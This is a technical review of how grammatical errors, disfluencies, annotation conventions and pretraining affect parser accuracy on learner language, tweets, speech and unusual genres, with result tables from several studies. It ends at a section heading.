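The treebank has 5,124 sentences from essays that upper-intermediate learners wrote for a Cambridge English exam. The learners had ten different first languages, and every sentence contains at least one error other than spelling or punctuation. Berzak and colleagues held back 500 sentences for testing. They trained a parser on the English Web Treebank (about 205,000 words of web text), on learner essays (about 79,000 words), and on both together.

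| Training text | UAS, original | UAS, corrected | LAS, original | LAS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 86.5 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 83.8 |
| Learner essays | 87.7 | 89.7 | 83.4 | 85.6 |
| Both | 90.3 | 92.2 | 86.3 | 88.3 |

Grammatical errors lowered UAS by 1.9 points and LAS by 2.2, averaged over the three rows. They also lowered the accuracy of UD part-of-speech tags by one point. The parser had no pretrained encoder, so its scores are out of date, but the drop from errors was nearly the same whichever text the parser had trained on.

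The choice of training text mattered more. Adding learner essays to the web text raised LAS by 4.8 points on the original sentences, and adding corrected essays raised it by 4.5 points on the corrected sentences. So very little of the gain can come from learning to handle errors. The parser must mainly have learned what exam essays are like and how these annotators labelled them. Berzak and colleagues point out that names, possessive pronouns and words like the "there" in "there is" are labelled differently in the web treebank.

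They also compared words inside an error with the other words in the original sentences:

| Training text | UAS, inside errors | UAS, elsewhere | LAS, inside errors | LAS, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 82.7 | 87.3 | 74.9 | 82.7 |
| Learner essays | 83.8 | 88.5 | 77.2 | 84.6 |
| Both | 86.3 | 91.1 | 80.4 | 87.4 |

Label accuracy was 6.6 points lower inside errors than elsewhere, and head accuracy was 4.7 points lower. This fits the example of "ask you the money", in which the error changes two labels but no heads. Across whole sentences, however, head accuracy fell more (1.9 points) than label accuracy (1.6 points). Missing words may explain this difference. A missing word can't be counted as "inside an error", so any accuracy lost because of it appears in the scores of the words around it.

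The overall score for the web-trained parser, 81.4, is an average of the scores inside errors and elsewhere, weighted by their shares of the words. With x for the share inside errors,

74.9x + 82.7(1 − x) = 81.4

which gives an x of about 16%. If those words had scored as well as the others, LAS would have been 82.7, still 1.1 points below the score for the corrected sentences. So about half of the 2.4-point loss seems to fall on words that the learner got right. The split is only rough, because learners may make more errors on words that are hard to parse anyway, such as prepositions.

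Berzak and colleagues grouped learners' sentences by their share of erroneous words. As that share rose, parsing accuracy fell on the original sentences but stayed almost constant on the corrected versions. The drop therefore cannot be explained just by learners making more errors in sentences with complicated structures, because the corrected versions would then have become harder to parse too.

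### Why learner essays can score above web text

A cost of about two points seems hard to reconcile with Caines and colleagues' finding that a newspaper-trained parser scored 84.5 UAS on these essays and only 74.4 on web text by mostly native writers. But their comparison measures something else, which becomes clear if one splits it into two parts:

web score − essay score = (web score − corrected essay score) + (corrected essay score − essay score)

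Two things separate a parser's accuracy on learner essays from its accuracy on web text. One is the difference in difficulty between web text and essays without errors, and the other is the effect of the errors, which can be isolated only by pairing each learner sentence with its corrected version. Caines and colleagues' parser scored 10.1 points higher on learner essays than on web text. If errors lowered its accuracy by about 1.9 points, as they did for Berzak and colleagues' parser, it would have scored about 12 points higher on corrected essays than on web text. The errors would then take away only a small part of that advantage. The two experiments used different parsers, so this is only an estimate.

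A likely reason is that exam essays consist of complete sentences in conventional formats such as letters and reports, while web text contains headings, links, signatures and fragments, which are rare in newspapers. Short sentences can't be the reason in this case, since the essays averaged 19 words per sentence and the web text 15.

Compared with newspapers, learners do write short sentences. Huang and colleagues tested seven versions of five parsers, mostly trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, and their average scores were:

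| Test text | Words per sentence | UAS | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner writing | 13.5 | 90.4 | 86.5 |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 23.5 | 92.5 | 90.1 |

UAS is only 2.1 points lower on learner writing than on newspaper text. Huang and colleagues found that UAS on the newspaper text fell as sentences got longer, and concluded that learners' short sentences offset part of the damage from their errors. They didn't compare sentences of equal length, so the size of this effect is unknown.

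Sentence length can make errors look more harmful than they are, as it can with hesitations. An earlier study by Geertzen and colleagues compared learners' sentences that contained errors with other sentences that didn't, and found a gap of 7.6 points in UAS and 8.8 in LAS. Much of this gap may come from length, because longer sentences tend to contain more errors. Berzak and colleagues' pairs avoid this problem, and show losses a quarter as large, at 1.9 points in UAS and 2.2 in LAS.

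### Which errors do the most damage

To find out which errors matter, Huang and colleagues took 344 sentences that contained both learner errors and parsing mistakes. They corrected the learner errors one at a time and in combinations, and parsed each new version. If a parsing mistake disappeared, they counted the corrected errors as its cause. By this measure, 63% of the learner errors caused at least one parsing mistake. The most damaging types were:

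| Learner error | Parsing mistakes caused |
|---|---|
| Wrong punctuation | 100 |
| Spelling | 76 |
| Capitalisation | 55 |
| Wrong argument structure | 54 |
| Missing punctuation | 47 |
| Missing article or other determiner | 44 |
| Missing preposition | 43 |

The first three types break conventions of writing rather than rules of grammar. The most common punctuation problem was a comma between two complete sentences, as in "I like my job, I work in a bank". The parser often treated the first sentence as a complement of the second. Newspapers use a comma this way after reported speech, as in "The bank will close, officials said", so this is a reasonable mistake for a parser trained on them. Some learners wrote "i" for "I", which the tagger labelled a foreign word, as Foster and colleagues' tagger had done in "i heart beltran".

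*Argument structure* means the set of subjects, objects and other phrases that go with a verb. Errors in argument structure can make the verb hard to recognise. One learner wrote that people "are over love their own babies", and the tagger wrongly tagged "love" as a noun. It also tagged "play" as a noun in "like play badminton", where "to" is missing.

Spelling errors may rank high simply because learners make so many of them. In *The Effect of Multiple Grammatical Errors on Processing Non-Native Writing*, Napoles, Cahill and Madnani (2016) measured the effect of each single error instead. They took 14,531 sentences from learLearners' essays that annotators had corrected, and applied all but one of the corrections to produce sentences with exactly one error. They then parsed each of these sentences and its fully corrected version, and compared the two parses with an F-measure for labelled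 links, on which identical parses score 100.

| Single error | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Punctuation, capitalisation or spelling | 8.9 |
| Verb tense or form | 8.0 |
| Word form | 6.8 |
| Preposition | 5.8 |
| Article or other determiner | 5.3 |
| Noun number | 3.6 |

Errors in writing conventions rank first here too, so frequency alone doesn't explain their place in Huang and colleagues' table. A wrong verb form does more than twice as much damage as a wrong noun ending. "Book" and "books" are both nouns and fit the same place in the tree, whereas a verb with the wrong ending can look like a noun or a modifier.

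Missing words lose some points automatically. The sentences averaged 26 words. If a learner leaves out one article and the parser handles the other 25 words exactly as before, the F-measure is

2 × 25 ÷ (25 + 26) ≈ 98%

and the loss is 2 points, although the parser has made no mistake. A wrong noun ending has no such built-in loss, because it leaves the number of words unchanged.

Each further error in a sentence lowered the parser's score by less than the one before. A verb error lowered the score by 8.0 points in an otherwise correct sentence and by between 5.1 and 7.3 points in a sentence that already had another error. The distance between two errors made almost no difference.

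Napoles and colleagues found that a single error changed the parse by 4 to 9 points, while Berzak and colleagues' sentences averaged 2.7 errors each and lost only about 2 points of LAS. The results differ because a changed parse isn't always a worse one. Napoles and colleagues had no human-made trees and treated the parse of the corrected sentence as the right answer. A parser that analysed "ask you the money" according to its literal reading would lose points in their test and none in Berzak and colleagues'. The parse of the corrected sentence is also sometimes wrong.

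Huang and colleagues' method also gives a high figure, because they counted the parsing mistakes that disappeared after a correction and did not subtract any new ones. They found that learner errors led to wrong heads for about 500 of 12,003 words, or 4 points of UAS. This is roughly twice Berzak and colleagues' estimate, although Huang and colleagues' sentences had fewer errors per word. The paired comparison against human-made trees is better for predicting how much accuracy a parser loses. The other two methods are more useful for ranking error types.

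### Errors and hesitations in learners' speech

Learners make grammatical errors and hesitate when they speak. Caines and Buttery (2014) transcribed 2,262 words from a business English speaking test for *The effect of disfluencies and learner errors on the parsing of spoken learner language*. The speakers were upper-intermediate learners whose first languages were Gujarati, Punjabi and Urdu. Per 100 words, they produced 14 disfluencies, six grammatical errors and three unidiomatic word choices, such as "class fellows" for "classmates".

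Caines and Buttery ran RASP, an older parser designed for writing, on several versions of the transcript. When RASP can't fit all the words of a sentence into one structure, it returns fragments. They counted every parse without fragments as a success.

| Version of the transcript | Successful parses |
|---|---|
| As spoken | 47.1% |
| Grammatical errors corrected | 48.4% |
| Choice of words improved | 50.3% |
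| Both corrections | 52.3% |
| Disfluencies removed | 62.3% |
| Disfluencies removed and both corrections | 71.5% |

Disfluencies seem to have been a bigger obstacle than grammatical errors. Removing them raised the success rate by 15 points, while correcting all the errors but leaving the disfluencies in raised it by only 5. The rise from 47% to 72% may not match the gain in accuracy, because a complete tree can still be wrong and there were no gold trees to check against.

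Correcting the errors helped more, by 9 points, once the disfluencies were gone. A sentence with both a false start and a missing verb may need both repairs before the parser can build a complete tree, so testing one repair at a time understates its value. The sample has so few words, however, that these differences could easily change in another one. One person made all the corrections, and removing disfluencies helped one of the two speakers whom Caines and Buttery examined separately more than the other.

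The tagger correctly tagged the hesitation "er" all 104 times, but it always mistagged "uh" as a verb, an adverb or a noun. A transcriber who preferred "uh" might therefore have produced a lower score from the same recordings.

### Training on learner writing and speech

Universal Dependencies' *UD English ESLSpok* describes a treebank of learner speech, with 2,320 sentences from interviews that tested learners' spoken English. At least two people annotated each sentence from scratch. The sentences average nine words and contain no vocatives, whereas a quarter of the names in child-parent conversation were vocatives.

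Kris Kyle, Masaki Eguchi and the treebank's other developers used it to measure how much learner data helps a parser with a pretrained encoder, RoBERTa-base. They trained one version on native English only, mostly from the English Web Treebank and GUM. They trained a second on the same native text plus the learner essays and learner speech. For a third, they removed some native text from this mixture so that the training set was about as large as the first version's. The parser received the correct word and sentence boundaries, and the scores are LAS.

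| Test text | Native only | Native and learner | Native and learner, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 88.4 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| GUM | 88.4 | 89.7 | 89.5 |
| Learner essays | 88.6 | 92.0 | 91.8 |
| Learner speech | 87.6 | 93.5 | 93.8 |

The parser was as accurate on Berzak and colleagues' learner essays as on web text, even though it was trained without any learner data and every sentence in the essays contains an error. It scored a point lower on learner speech, but that test set has only 2,266 words, so the difference could be due to chance.

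Training on learner data raised the parser's labeled attachment score (LAS) by more than 3 points on essays and about 6 on speech. The gains were almost the same when the total amount of training data stayed constant, so they come from the kind of text rather than the quantity. Learner speech then had the highest score of all, so the parser trained only on native data had lost accuracy on sentences that are quite easy for a parser with suitable training.

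This experiment can't show whether the parser learned to handle errors, hesitations, interview answers or the annotators' habits, because the test sentences had no corrected versions. Berzak and colleagues' results suggest that learning to handle errors accounted for only a small part of the improvement, at least for the essays. Training on the learner data even raised accuracy on web text by a point, which can hardly be because web writers make the same errors as learners.

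An overall LAS is also of limited use to researchers who study language learning, since they usually count particular structures. *ASC analyzer* (2025), which presents a program for finding verbs and their arguments, cites a study in which measures of these patterns accounted for 44% of the variation in learners' speaking scores. Argument structure errors are among the learner errors that cause the most parsing mistakes, and Huang and colleagues' parser labelled objects as subjects 13 times because of learner errors. Such mistakes could distort these measures even if the overall LAS is high.

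For this reason, *Evaluating NLP Models with Written and Spoken L2 Samples* (Kyle and Eguchi, 2024) tested popular taggers and parsers on individual structures, such as adjectives and the nouns they modify. Kyle and Eguchi used written and spoken English by native speakers and learners, and compared standard models with models adapted to learner language. They also checked the averages that researchers calculate for whole texts, which matter because a program can misparse single sentences and still rank the texts correctly.

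### Learner Spanish

Evidence from Spanish suggests that a small amount of learner data can train a useful parser, but that adding it to a large native treebank helps little. Pulido, Pugh and Liu (2025), in *I Speak for the Árboles*, annotated 23 essays by students of Spanish at an American university, some of whom had grown up with the language at home. The resulting treebank has 6,604 tokens, four fifths of them for training. The native treebank, AnCora, is mostly news. All three parsers used a multilingual pretrained encoder and were tested on sentences from the learner essays.

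| Training data | Tokens | UAS | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner essays | about 5,000 | 85.4 | 79.2 |
| AnCora | about 453,000 | 89.0 | 81.6 |
| Both | about 458,000 | 89.0 | 82.4 |

The parser trained on learner essays had about a ninetieth as much data as the one trained on AnCora, but its LAS was only 2.4 points lower. Adding the essays to AnCora raised LAS by 0.8 points but did not improve UAS. The test set has about 1,300 tokens, so each score has a margin of error of about 2 points, and the 0.8-point gain could be due to chance. The English experiment used about 95,000 tokens of learner data, which may be why its gains were much larger.

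Pulido and colleagues wondered whether the native text was outweighing the learner essays, so they combined the essays with smaller samples from AnCora. LAS was about 82 with 15,000 tokens of news added, and adding more hardly raised it.

Some of the parsing mistakes involve real learner errors. One student left out the preposition before the verb in "Durante mi transición aprender el idioma inglés" ("During my transition learn the English language"), and the parser attached "idioma" to the wrong word. But the parser trained only on essays also failed on correct Spanish. In "a mi padre le dieron un premio" ("they gave my father a prize"), it labelled "padre" as the subject. Spanish speakers often leave out the subject, and 5,000 tokens of training data did not contain enough examples for the parser to learn this.

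## How much of the drop comes from the answer key

Every parsing score so far has counted a word as wrong when the parser's choice differed from the gold annotation. Usually the parser has made a mistake, but a good parse can also be marked wrong. This can happen when the test treebank follows different annotation rules from the training treebank, or when a sentence has two acceptable analyses and the answer key contains only one. In both cases, the measured drop in accuracy is larger than the real one.

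### Newspaper rules and biomedical rules

In *Frustratingly Hard Domain Adaptation for Dependency Parsing*, Dredze, Blitzer and colleagues (2007) made an early case for blaming the annotation rules. They had entered a competition to adapt a newspaper-trained parser to new domains using only unannotated text from those domains. Their parser found the right head for 90% of words in the *Wall Street Journal* and 84% in biomedical text about cancer. Accuracy fell by 2 points for verbs, 9 for nouns and 23 for numbers. Nouns made up a third of the biomedical words and numbers just under 4%, so the two account for nearly 4 of the 6 points.

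The two treebanks differ in how they annotate noun phrases. In the *Journal*, every other word of "the New York State Insurance Department" depends on "Department". The biomedical annotators gave such phrases more structure, as in "the detoxication enzyme glutathione transferase P1-1". The table shows "the" and "detoxication" depending on "enzyme", but this is an assumption, since Dredze and colleagues don't state it.

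| Word | Head in the biomedical treebank | Head chosen by the parser |
|---|---|---|
| the | enzyme | P1-1 |
| detoxication | enzyme | P1-1 |
| enzyme | a word outside the phrase | P1-1 |
| glutathione | transferase | P1-1 |
| transferase | P1-1 | P1-1 |
| P1-1 | enzyme | a word outside the phrase |

The parser applied the newspaper rules perfectly but got one word in six right, because the answer key followed different rules. No amount of raw biomedical text could have taught it those rules. Dredze and colleagues think this is why no team in the competition improved much on an unadapted parser. Their own parser, without any adaptation, had the best unlabelled score on one test set and the second best on the other.

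They also ran a simpler parser and forced it to get every link between two nouns right, which raised its accuracy on the biomedical text from 78% to 87%. This shows where the errors were but not what caused them, since the score would also have risen if noun phrases about enzymes were simply hard to parse. Unfamiliar words are another possible cause. The parser lost 4 points on links between two known words and 26 on links between two unknown ones. Most of the unknown words were nouns, so it is hard to separate the effects of vocabulary and annotation rules.

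### spaCy on child-parent conversation

A mismatch in annotation rules can still produce a very low score for a modern parser. Padovani and colleagues tested CAIT, their parser for child-parent conversation, alongside spaCy, a popular toolkit whose parser has a pretrained encoder. SpaCy's parser learned from trees that a program had converted from OntoNotes. These trees do not follow Universal Dependencies (UD), so the researchers translated the parser's labels into UD labels before scoring.

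| Parser | UAS | LAS |
|---|---|---|
| spaCy, labels converted | 68.1 | 61.5 |
| Stanza, trained on general UD treebanks | 89.2 | 85.2 |

Translating the labels doesn't change the heads, which often differ between the two schemes. For example, the main word of "Who's that?" is "who" in UD but the verb "'s" in spaCy's scheme.

| Word | Head in UD | Head in spaCy's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Who | root | 's |
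| 's | Who | root |
| that | Who | 's |
| ? | Who | 's |

A perfect spaCy parse of this question would have an unlabeled attachment score (UAS) of zero. Parents often ask young children questions like this. The older treatment of prepositions lowers scores further, and it probably lowered Caines and colleagues' scores on telephone speech.

The gap between the two parsers is 21.1 points of UAS, which ignores labels, and 23.7 points of LAS, which counts them, so nearly all of it comes from heads. Different rules for choosing heads are probably the main cause. Some of the gap must also be real errors, but measuring how much would require converting spaCy's heads as well as its labels. Until someone does that, we can learn very little from the 61.5 about how well spaCy handles family conversation.

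### Different rules within Universal Dependencies

Using UD for both treebanks reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Domain Adaptation in Dependency Parsing via Transformation Based Error Driven Learning*, Mukherjee and Kübler point out that corpora from different domains can differ in annotation even when they share guidelines. Speech, tweets and learner language are especially prone to this because the guidelines cover them least.

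Unifying annotation rules takes a lot of work. Yang and colleagues built the treebank behind CAIT's parser by merging three treebanks, each with its own adaptation of UD. One used an older version of UD, and all three had their own subtypes of *reparandum*, the label for abandoned words, and *parataxis*. Yang and colleagues also changed the label of words like "up" in "get up" from adverb to particle. The new rule is hard to apply because it depends on whether the phrase's meaning can be predicted from its parts, so "down" is an adverb in "slide down" but "on" is a particle in "hold on". CAIT's parser mislabels some adverbs as particles and some particles as adverbs.

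For tweets, annotation rules can differ on heads as well as labels. The invented retweet "RT @sam: want the red one #shoes" has eight tokens. Liu and colleagues, who made Tweebank v2, attach the user name and the colon to "RT". In the Italian Twitter treebank from 2017, both depend on the main word, "want". The two treebanks also use different labels for "RT" and the hashtag. A parser that applied the Italian conventions perfectly would therefore score only 75% UAS and 50% LAS under Tweebank's rules.

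Older English tweet treebanks differ even more. In the first Tweebank, annotators could leave words out of the tree and give a tweet several roots. According to Liu and colleagues, neither that treebank nor the one by Foster and colleagues had rules for missing words or lists.

For learner language, Masciolini, Berdicevskis and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Second Language in Universal Dependencies*, compared the rules of five treebanks, one each for Chinese, English, Italian, Korean and Russian. They found no consistent practice:

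| Learner's error | One solution | Another solution |
|---|---|---|
| Two words written as one | Italian: split them | Korean: leave them together |
| Missing preposition or particle | English and Russian: treat the noun as an object | Korean: annotate as if the particle were there |
| Word of the wrong class | Italian: tag the word the learner meant | Chinese: tag the word as written, often with an unspecific relation |

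These differences make it risky to conclude that a parser handles learner Korean better than learner Italian. They can't explain a parser's drop in accuracy within one language, because each treebank is in a different language.

Masciolini and colleagues recommend describing each word as the learner wrote it but taking the intended meaning into account in the tree. An annotator following this advice might well choose the intended tree for "I have to ask you the money", which differs from the literal tree in two labels. They also mention common rules proposed by Dobrovoljc for speech and by Sanguinetti and colleagues for social media.

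Dobrovoljc and Martinc changed the annotation rules of their treebank of spoken Slovenian in six ways. For instance, they attached abandoned words to the head of the replacement instead of to the replacement itself. LAS changed by 1.1 points or less in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was a gain of 2.2 points from attaching marks for pauses and noises to the preceding word. Because they changed the training and test trees together, the parser always learned the rules it was tested on. Their experiment shows that parsers can learn either convention about equally well, but it did not measure how much accuracy a parser loses when it is trained on one and tested on the other.

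### When annotators disagree about a tweet

Annotators who follow the same rules sometimes parse the same sentence differently. Liu and colleagues found that annotators of the tweets in Tweebank v2 agreed on 96.6% of part-of-speech tags, 88.8% of heads, and 84.3% of heads and labels together. Names caused almost a third of the disagreements about tags. "Fix you", for example, could be a verb with its object or the title of a Coldplay song.

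Some tweets are ambiguous, such as the invented example "my sister stuck at the airport". It could be a statement without "is", with "stuck" as the main word and "sister" as its subject. It could also be a photo caption, with "sister" as the main word and "stuck" modifying it. Two of the six words have different heads in the two trees, so a parser that chose a different reading from the annotator would have a UAS of 67% without having made a mistake.

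The agreement figures may be too high, because annotators produced most of the treebank by correcting a parser's output instead of starting from nothing. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) found that this method draws annotators towards the parser's choices, which makes the annotation worse and makes parsers seem more accurate than they are. Two annotators who start with the same automatic tree will agree on every error that both overlook, so the answer key can count a parser's mistakes as correct, as well as penalise its good choices.

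Liu and colleagues' ensemble of 20 parsers scored 79.4 LAS on Tweebank v2, 4.9 points below the annotators' 84.3. The later SuPar-BERTweet reached 83.4, about a point below the annotators. Further gains on this test would therefore be hard to interpret, because they could come from better parsing or from closer imitation of the annotators' habits.

### GENTLE: eight unusual genres

Aoyama, Behzad and colleagues (2023) compared a parser directly with a second human in *GENTLE*, a challenge set of 17,797 tokens from eight genres that differ as much as possible from those in GUM, the mixed-genre corpus. They trained Stanza on GUM, and its LAS fell from 87.2 on GUM's own test set to 72.4 on GENTLE. Because GENTLE follows GUM's annotation scheme, differences in rules should account for only a small part of this drop.

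For each genre, another annotator analysed the opening 200 to 250 words of a text. The last two columns below show how closely this annotation and the parser's output each match the gold annotation. All scores are LAS.

| Genre | Parser, all texts | Second annotator, openings | Parser, openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat letters | 82.8 | 90.5 | 85.6 |
| Live esports commentary | 78.8 | 81.6 | 79.4 |
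| Medical notes | 77.6 | 87.0 | 83.4 |
| Legal documents | 74.0 | 83.5 | 82.8 |
| Poetry | 71.7 | 88.4 | 87.6 |
| Dictionary entries | 70.8 | 73.0 | 59.0 |
| Mathematical proofs | 65.6 | 83.6 | 50.7 |
| Course syllabuses | 59.9 | 89.5 | 81.1 |
| All eight | 72.4 | 84.7 | 76.2 |

The first column isn't comparable with the other two, because the parser had to find the word boundaries in the full texts but received them for the openings. Openings can also be easier or harder to parse than the rest of a text.

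On esports commentary, the parser did almost as well as the second annotator. The percentages are consistent with a 228-word opening in which the annotator matched the gold annotation on 186 words and the parser on 181. In a sample this small, each score has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so the five-word difference is weak evidence that the annotator was more accurate. The commentary has long chains of loosely connected events, such as "Jović scoring, van de Beek and Ibrahimovic coming on 3-1", which can be parsed in many ways.

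On mathematical proofs, by contrast, the second annotator scored 83.6 and the parser 50.7, so most of the parser's errors there can't be due to ambiguity. Nearly a quarter of the words in the proofs never occur in GUM.

The tree an annotator draws can also depend on specialist knowledge. In the legal citation "410 U.S. 113", 410 is the volume and 113 identifies the case. One annotator made 113 the head and the other chose 410. Both choices are reasonable, and a clearer guideline would settle which one to use.

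Over all eight openings, the second annotator differed from the gold annotation on 15% of the words and the parser on 24%. Because the annotator and the parser may have gone wrong on different words, we can't conclude that human disagreement explains well over half of the parser's errors. We also don't know how much of the 14.8-point drop from GUM to GENTLE is due to greater disagreement. To estimate that, we would also need a second annotator's score on GUM's ordinary test texts.

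### Why a parser can beat human agreement

Human agreement is a useful reference point for a parser's score, but a parser can exceed it without understanding the text better than the annotators do. People often mistake it for the highest score a parser could reach.

Suppose a word has two acceptable analyses, and each annotator independently chooses the more popular one with probability p. Two annotators then agree with probability

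p² + (1 − p)²

Suppose some words have two plausible analyses, and each annotator independently picks the more popular one with probability p. If p is 70%, two annotators agree on 58% of these words, while a parser that always picks the more popular analysis matches one annotator's gold annotation on 70%. The parser's rate is higher whenever p is between 50% and 100%. If a fifth of all words are ambiguous in this way and everyone gets the rest right, the annotators agree on 91.6% of all words and the parser scores 94%.

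On the poetry openings in GENTLE, the parser found slightly more heads than the second annotator (90.4% against 90.1%), though the difference is less than one word. The second annotator was also at a disadvantage, because validation programs had checked the gold trees for errors such as impossible combinations of tag and label, but nobody ran these checks on the second annotation. Some of the disagreements must therefore be slips, and the second annotation would probably have scored higher with the same checks.

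### Flex-UD: a more tolerant score

If a gold tree is only one of several acceptable analyses, a score could give credit for the others. In *Lost in Speech*, Tyagi, Kellert and colleagues (2026) propose such a score, Flex-UD, and test it on SpokeBench, a set of 160 sentences from recorded conversations in which speakers switch between English and Spanish. They deliberately chose sentences with repetitions, missing words, fillers and other difficulties. At least two people annotated each sentence, and experts settled the cases that reviewers considered borderline or unacceptable. On 50 of the sentences, agreement corrected for chance was 0.80, where 1 is perfect.

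Flex-UD scores five parts of a parse separately, each on a scale up to 100:

raw = 0.10 × word splitting + 0.05 × word numbering + 0.15 × tags + 0.25 × heads + 0.45 × labels

Flex-UD = raw × (1 − P), rounded to a whole number

P is a penalty between 0 and 1. A minor error, such as confusing an object with a similar relation, raises it by 0.01 to 0.05, and a serious one, such as a link to a word that doesn't exist, raises it by 0.25 to 0.6.

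Tyagi and colleagues compared Trankit, an ordinary multilingual parser, with three language models. The models followed four prompts in turn to mark features of speech, adjust the word divisions, build the parse tree and check it.

| System | Tags | UAS | LAS | Flex-UD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trankit | 9.4 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 11.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 20.8 | 9.7 | 6.2 | 18.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 57.6 | 43.8 | 28.6 | 55.7 |
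| GPT-4.1 | 79.2 | 47.4 | 35.0 | 72.8 |

GPT-4.1 scores 35.0 on one scale and 72.8 on the other, but this doesn't mean that half of its apparent errors were acceptable. The scales measure different things, as the faulty parse of "I want the red one" from the first section shows. That parse, which treated "red" as a noun, had a LAS of 60%. With one wrong tag, one wrong head and one wrong label in five words, the raw Flex-UD score is

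0.10 × 100 + 0.05 × 100 + 0.15 × 80 + 0.25 × 80 + 0.45 × 80 = 83

Unlike LAS, Flex-UD gives partial credit when only the head or only the label is right, and it adds points for correct tags and word splitting. Before any penalty, it therefore scores the parse 23 points higher than LAS does, even though the parse is indefensible.

Tyagi and colleagues chose the weights by hand. Swapping the head and label weights would lower GPT-4.1's raw score by only about 2 points, so the exact values matter less than the decision to count labels separately from heads. The penalties seem to have mattered even less. The published part scores give GPT-4.1 at most 74.3 before penalties, so the penalties took off no more than about 2%, which is surprisingly little for a system that got so many heads wrong. On sentences with fillers, the formula allows at most 73.3, but the published Flex-UD score is 75.1, so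 some of these figures must be wrong or come from a different calculation.

Flex-UD ranks the four systems on SpokeBench in the same order as LAS does. A better test of Flex-UD would be to check whether its scores agree with linguists' judgments of which parses are acceptable.

Trankit's results need checking before anyone uses them as a baseline. A UAS of 5.2 is far below even the 54.0 of Caines and colleagues' newspaper-trained parser on telephone speech. Tagging is much easier than parsing, and Trankit got fewer than one tag in ten right. One possible cause is a misalignment of words. SpokeBench splits contractions and joins fixed expressions such as "you know" into one token. Suppose a parser keeps them apart in "you know I want it", and the scoring program compares words by position:

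| Position | Gold annotation | Parser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | you_know, interjection | you, pronoun |
| 2 | I, pronoun | know, verb |
| 3 | want, verb | I, pronoun |
| 4 | it, pronoun | want, verb |
| 5 | none | it, pronoun |

A parser that splits or joins words differently from the answer key can have every tag and head marked wrong, even if it has analysed the sentence correctly. The language models' prompts included the rules for splitting and joining words and a list of permitted labels, which Trankit did not receive. Some of GPT-4.1's lead may therefore come from being given the answer key's conventions. A fairer comparison would give every system the same tokens.

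Ambiguity is probably not the main reason for GPT-4.1's low LAS either. The annotators rated sentences with missing words among the hardest and most ambiguous, and found fillers and contractions easy. GPT-4.1 scored 33.6 LAS on sentences with missing words, 31.6 on sentences with fillers and 31.7 on sentences with English contractions. Each group has only ten sentences, but if ambiguity were the main cause, the score for missing words should have been clearly lower than the other two.

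## What reduces the loss: new data, normalization and pretraining

A parser can fail on a new kind of text because its training data lacks the words or has few examples of the structures, or because the new text's annotators followed different conventions. No remedy solves all three problems. Most current parsers already use a pretrained encoder, so the value of other remedies depends on which problems the encoder doesn't solve.

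### What pretraining on raw text adds

Neural parsers have millions of adjustable values, which might make them fit their training text too closely and transfer worse than older parsers. *Cross-Domain Generalization of Neural Constituency Parsers* (Fried, Kitaev and Klein, 2019) tested this with phrase-structure parsers trained only on the *Wall Street Journal*. BLLIP is an older parser with hand-designed features, and In-Order is a neural parser that builds the tree step by step. The scores are F-measures.

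| Test text | BLLIP | In-Order | In-Order with BERT | Errors removed by BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 91.5 | 91.5 | 95.7 | 50% |
| Brown (mostly fiction) | 85.9 | 85.6 | 93.5 | 55% |
| English Web Treebank | 79.9 | 79.1 | 89.3 | 49% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 79.6 | 80.3 | 87.8 | 38% |

BLLIP and In-Order score the same on newspaper text and within a point of each other on all other text, so the neural design did not make transfer worse.

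Fried and colleagues conclude that BERT generally helps no more on unfamiliar text than on the newspaper. That is true of the share of errors removed, which is

1 − (100 − new score) ÷ (100 − old score)

In points, however, BERT adds 10.2 on web text and 4.2 on the newspaper, so the gap between the two shrinks from 12.4 points to 6.4. Halving the errors on both removes more from web text because it had more to begin with.

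BERT doesn't always halve the errors. On Chinese broadcast conversation it removed only 25% of them, and the gap between conversation and the Chinese newswire test stayed at 16 points. For English, Fried and colleagues suggest that the benefit may depend on how closely the test text resembles the pretraining text. BERT was pretrained on books and Wikipedia, and it helped most on Brown and least on biomedical abstracts.

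Yang, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges to Open-Domain Constituency Parsing*, extended the comparison to 25 test sets. They annotated 1,000 sentences each of typed dialogue, forum posts, law, literature and product reviews, and added existing treebanks such as Switchboard. They also measured how far each text differs from the newspaper in its grammar rules, such as "a noun phrase consists of an article and a noun". With P and Q for the frequencies of the rules in the two texts and M for their average, the measure is

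JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(x) log(P(x) ÷ M(x)) + ½ Σ Q(x) log(Q(x) ÷ M(x))

It is 0 when both texts use every rule equally often. The last two columns give F-measures for another neural parser.

| Test text | Words not in the training data | Difference in grammar rules | Without BERT | With BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 3% | 0.03 | 93.1 | 95.7 |
| Law | 7% | 0.12 | 84.1 | 92.1 |
| Forum posts | 6% | 0.14 | 78.6 | 87.0 |
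| Biomedical abstracts | 26% | 0.16 | 81.4 | 86.6 |
| Typed dialogue | 6% | 0.16 | 79.1 | 86.3 |
| Literature | 11% | 0.15 | 76.0 | 86.3 |
| Switchboard | 4% | 0.20 | 76.1 | 84.5 |
| Reviews | 7% | 0.16 | 76.2 | 84.3 |

The share of unknown words predicts these scores poorly. Law and reviews have the same share, but their scores differ by almost 8 points, and Switchboard has hardly any unknown words. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy across the test sets followed differences in grammar rules much more closely than the share of unknown words.

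Most structures in the five new genres still appear in the newspaper training data. According to *Fast Rule-Based Decoding* (2022), 25% to 35% of the distinct rules in these genres never occur in that data, but the rules that do occur there account for more than 95.8% of all uses. The genres differ mostly in how common each structure is, which is the label shift that causes vocatives to be mislabeled as subjects.

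In the Switchboard row, BERT adds 8.4 points with the parser and test held constant. Pretraining on writing therefore helps with telephone speech more than the work on disfluencies suggested. That earlier comparison relied on scores from separate studies.

### Annotating a little target text

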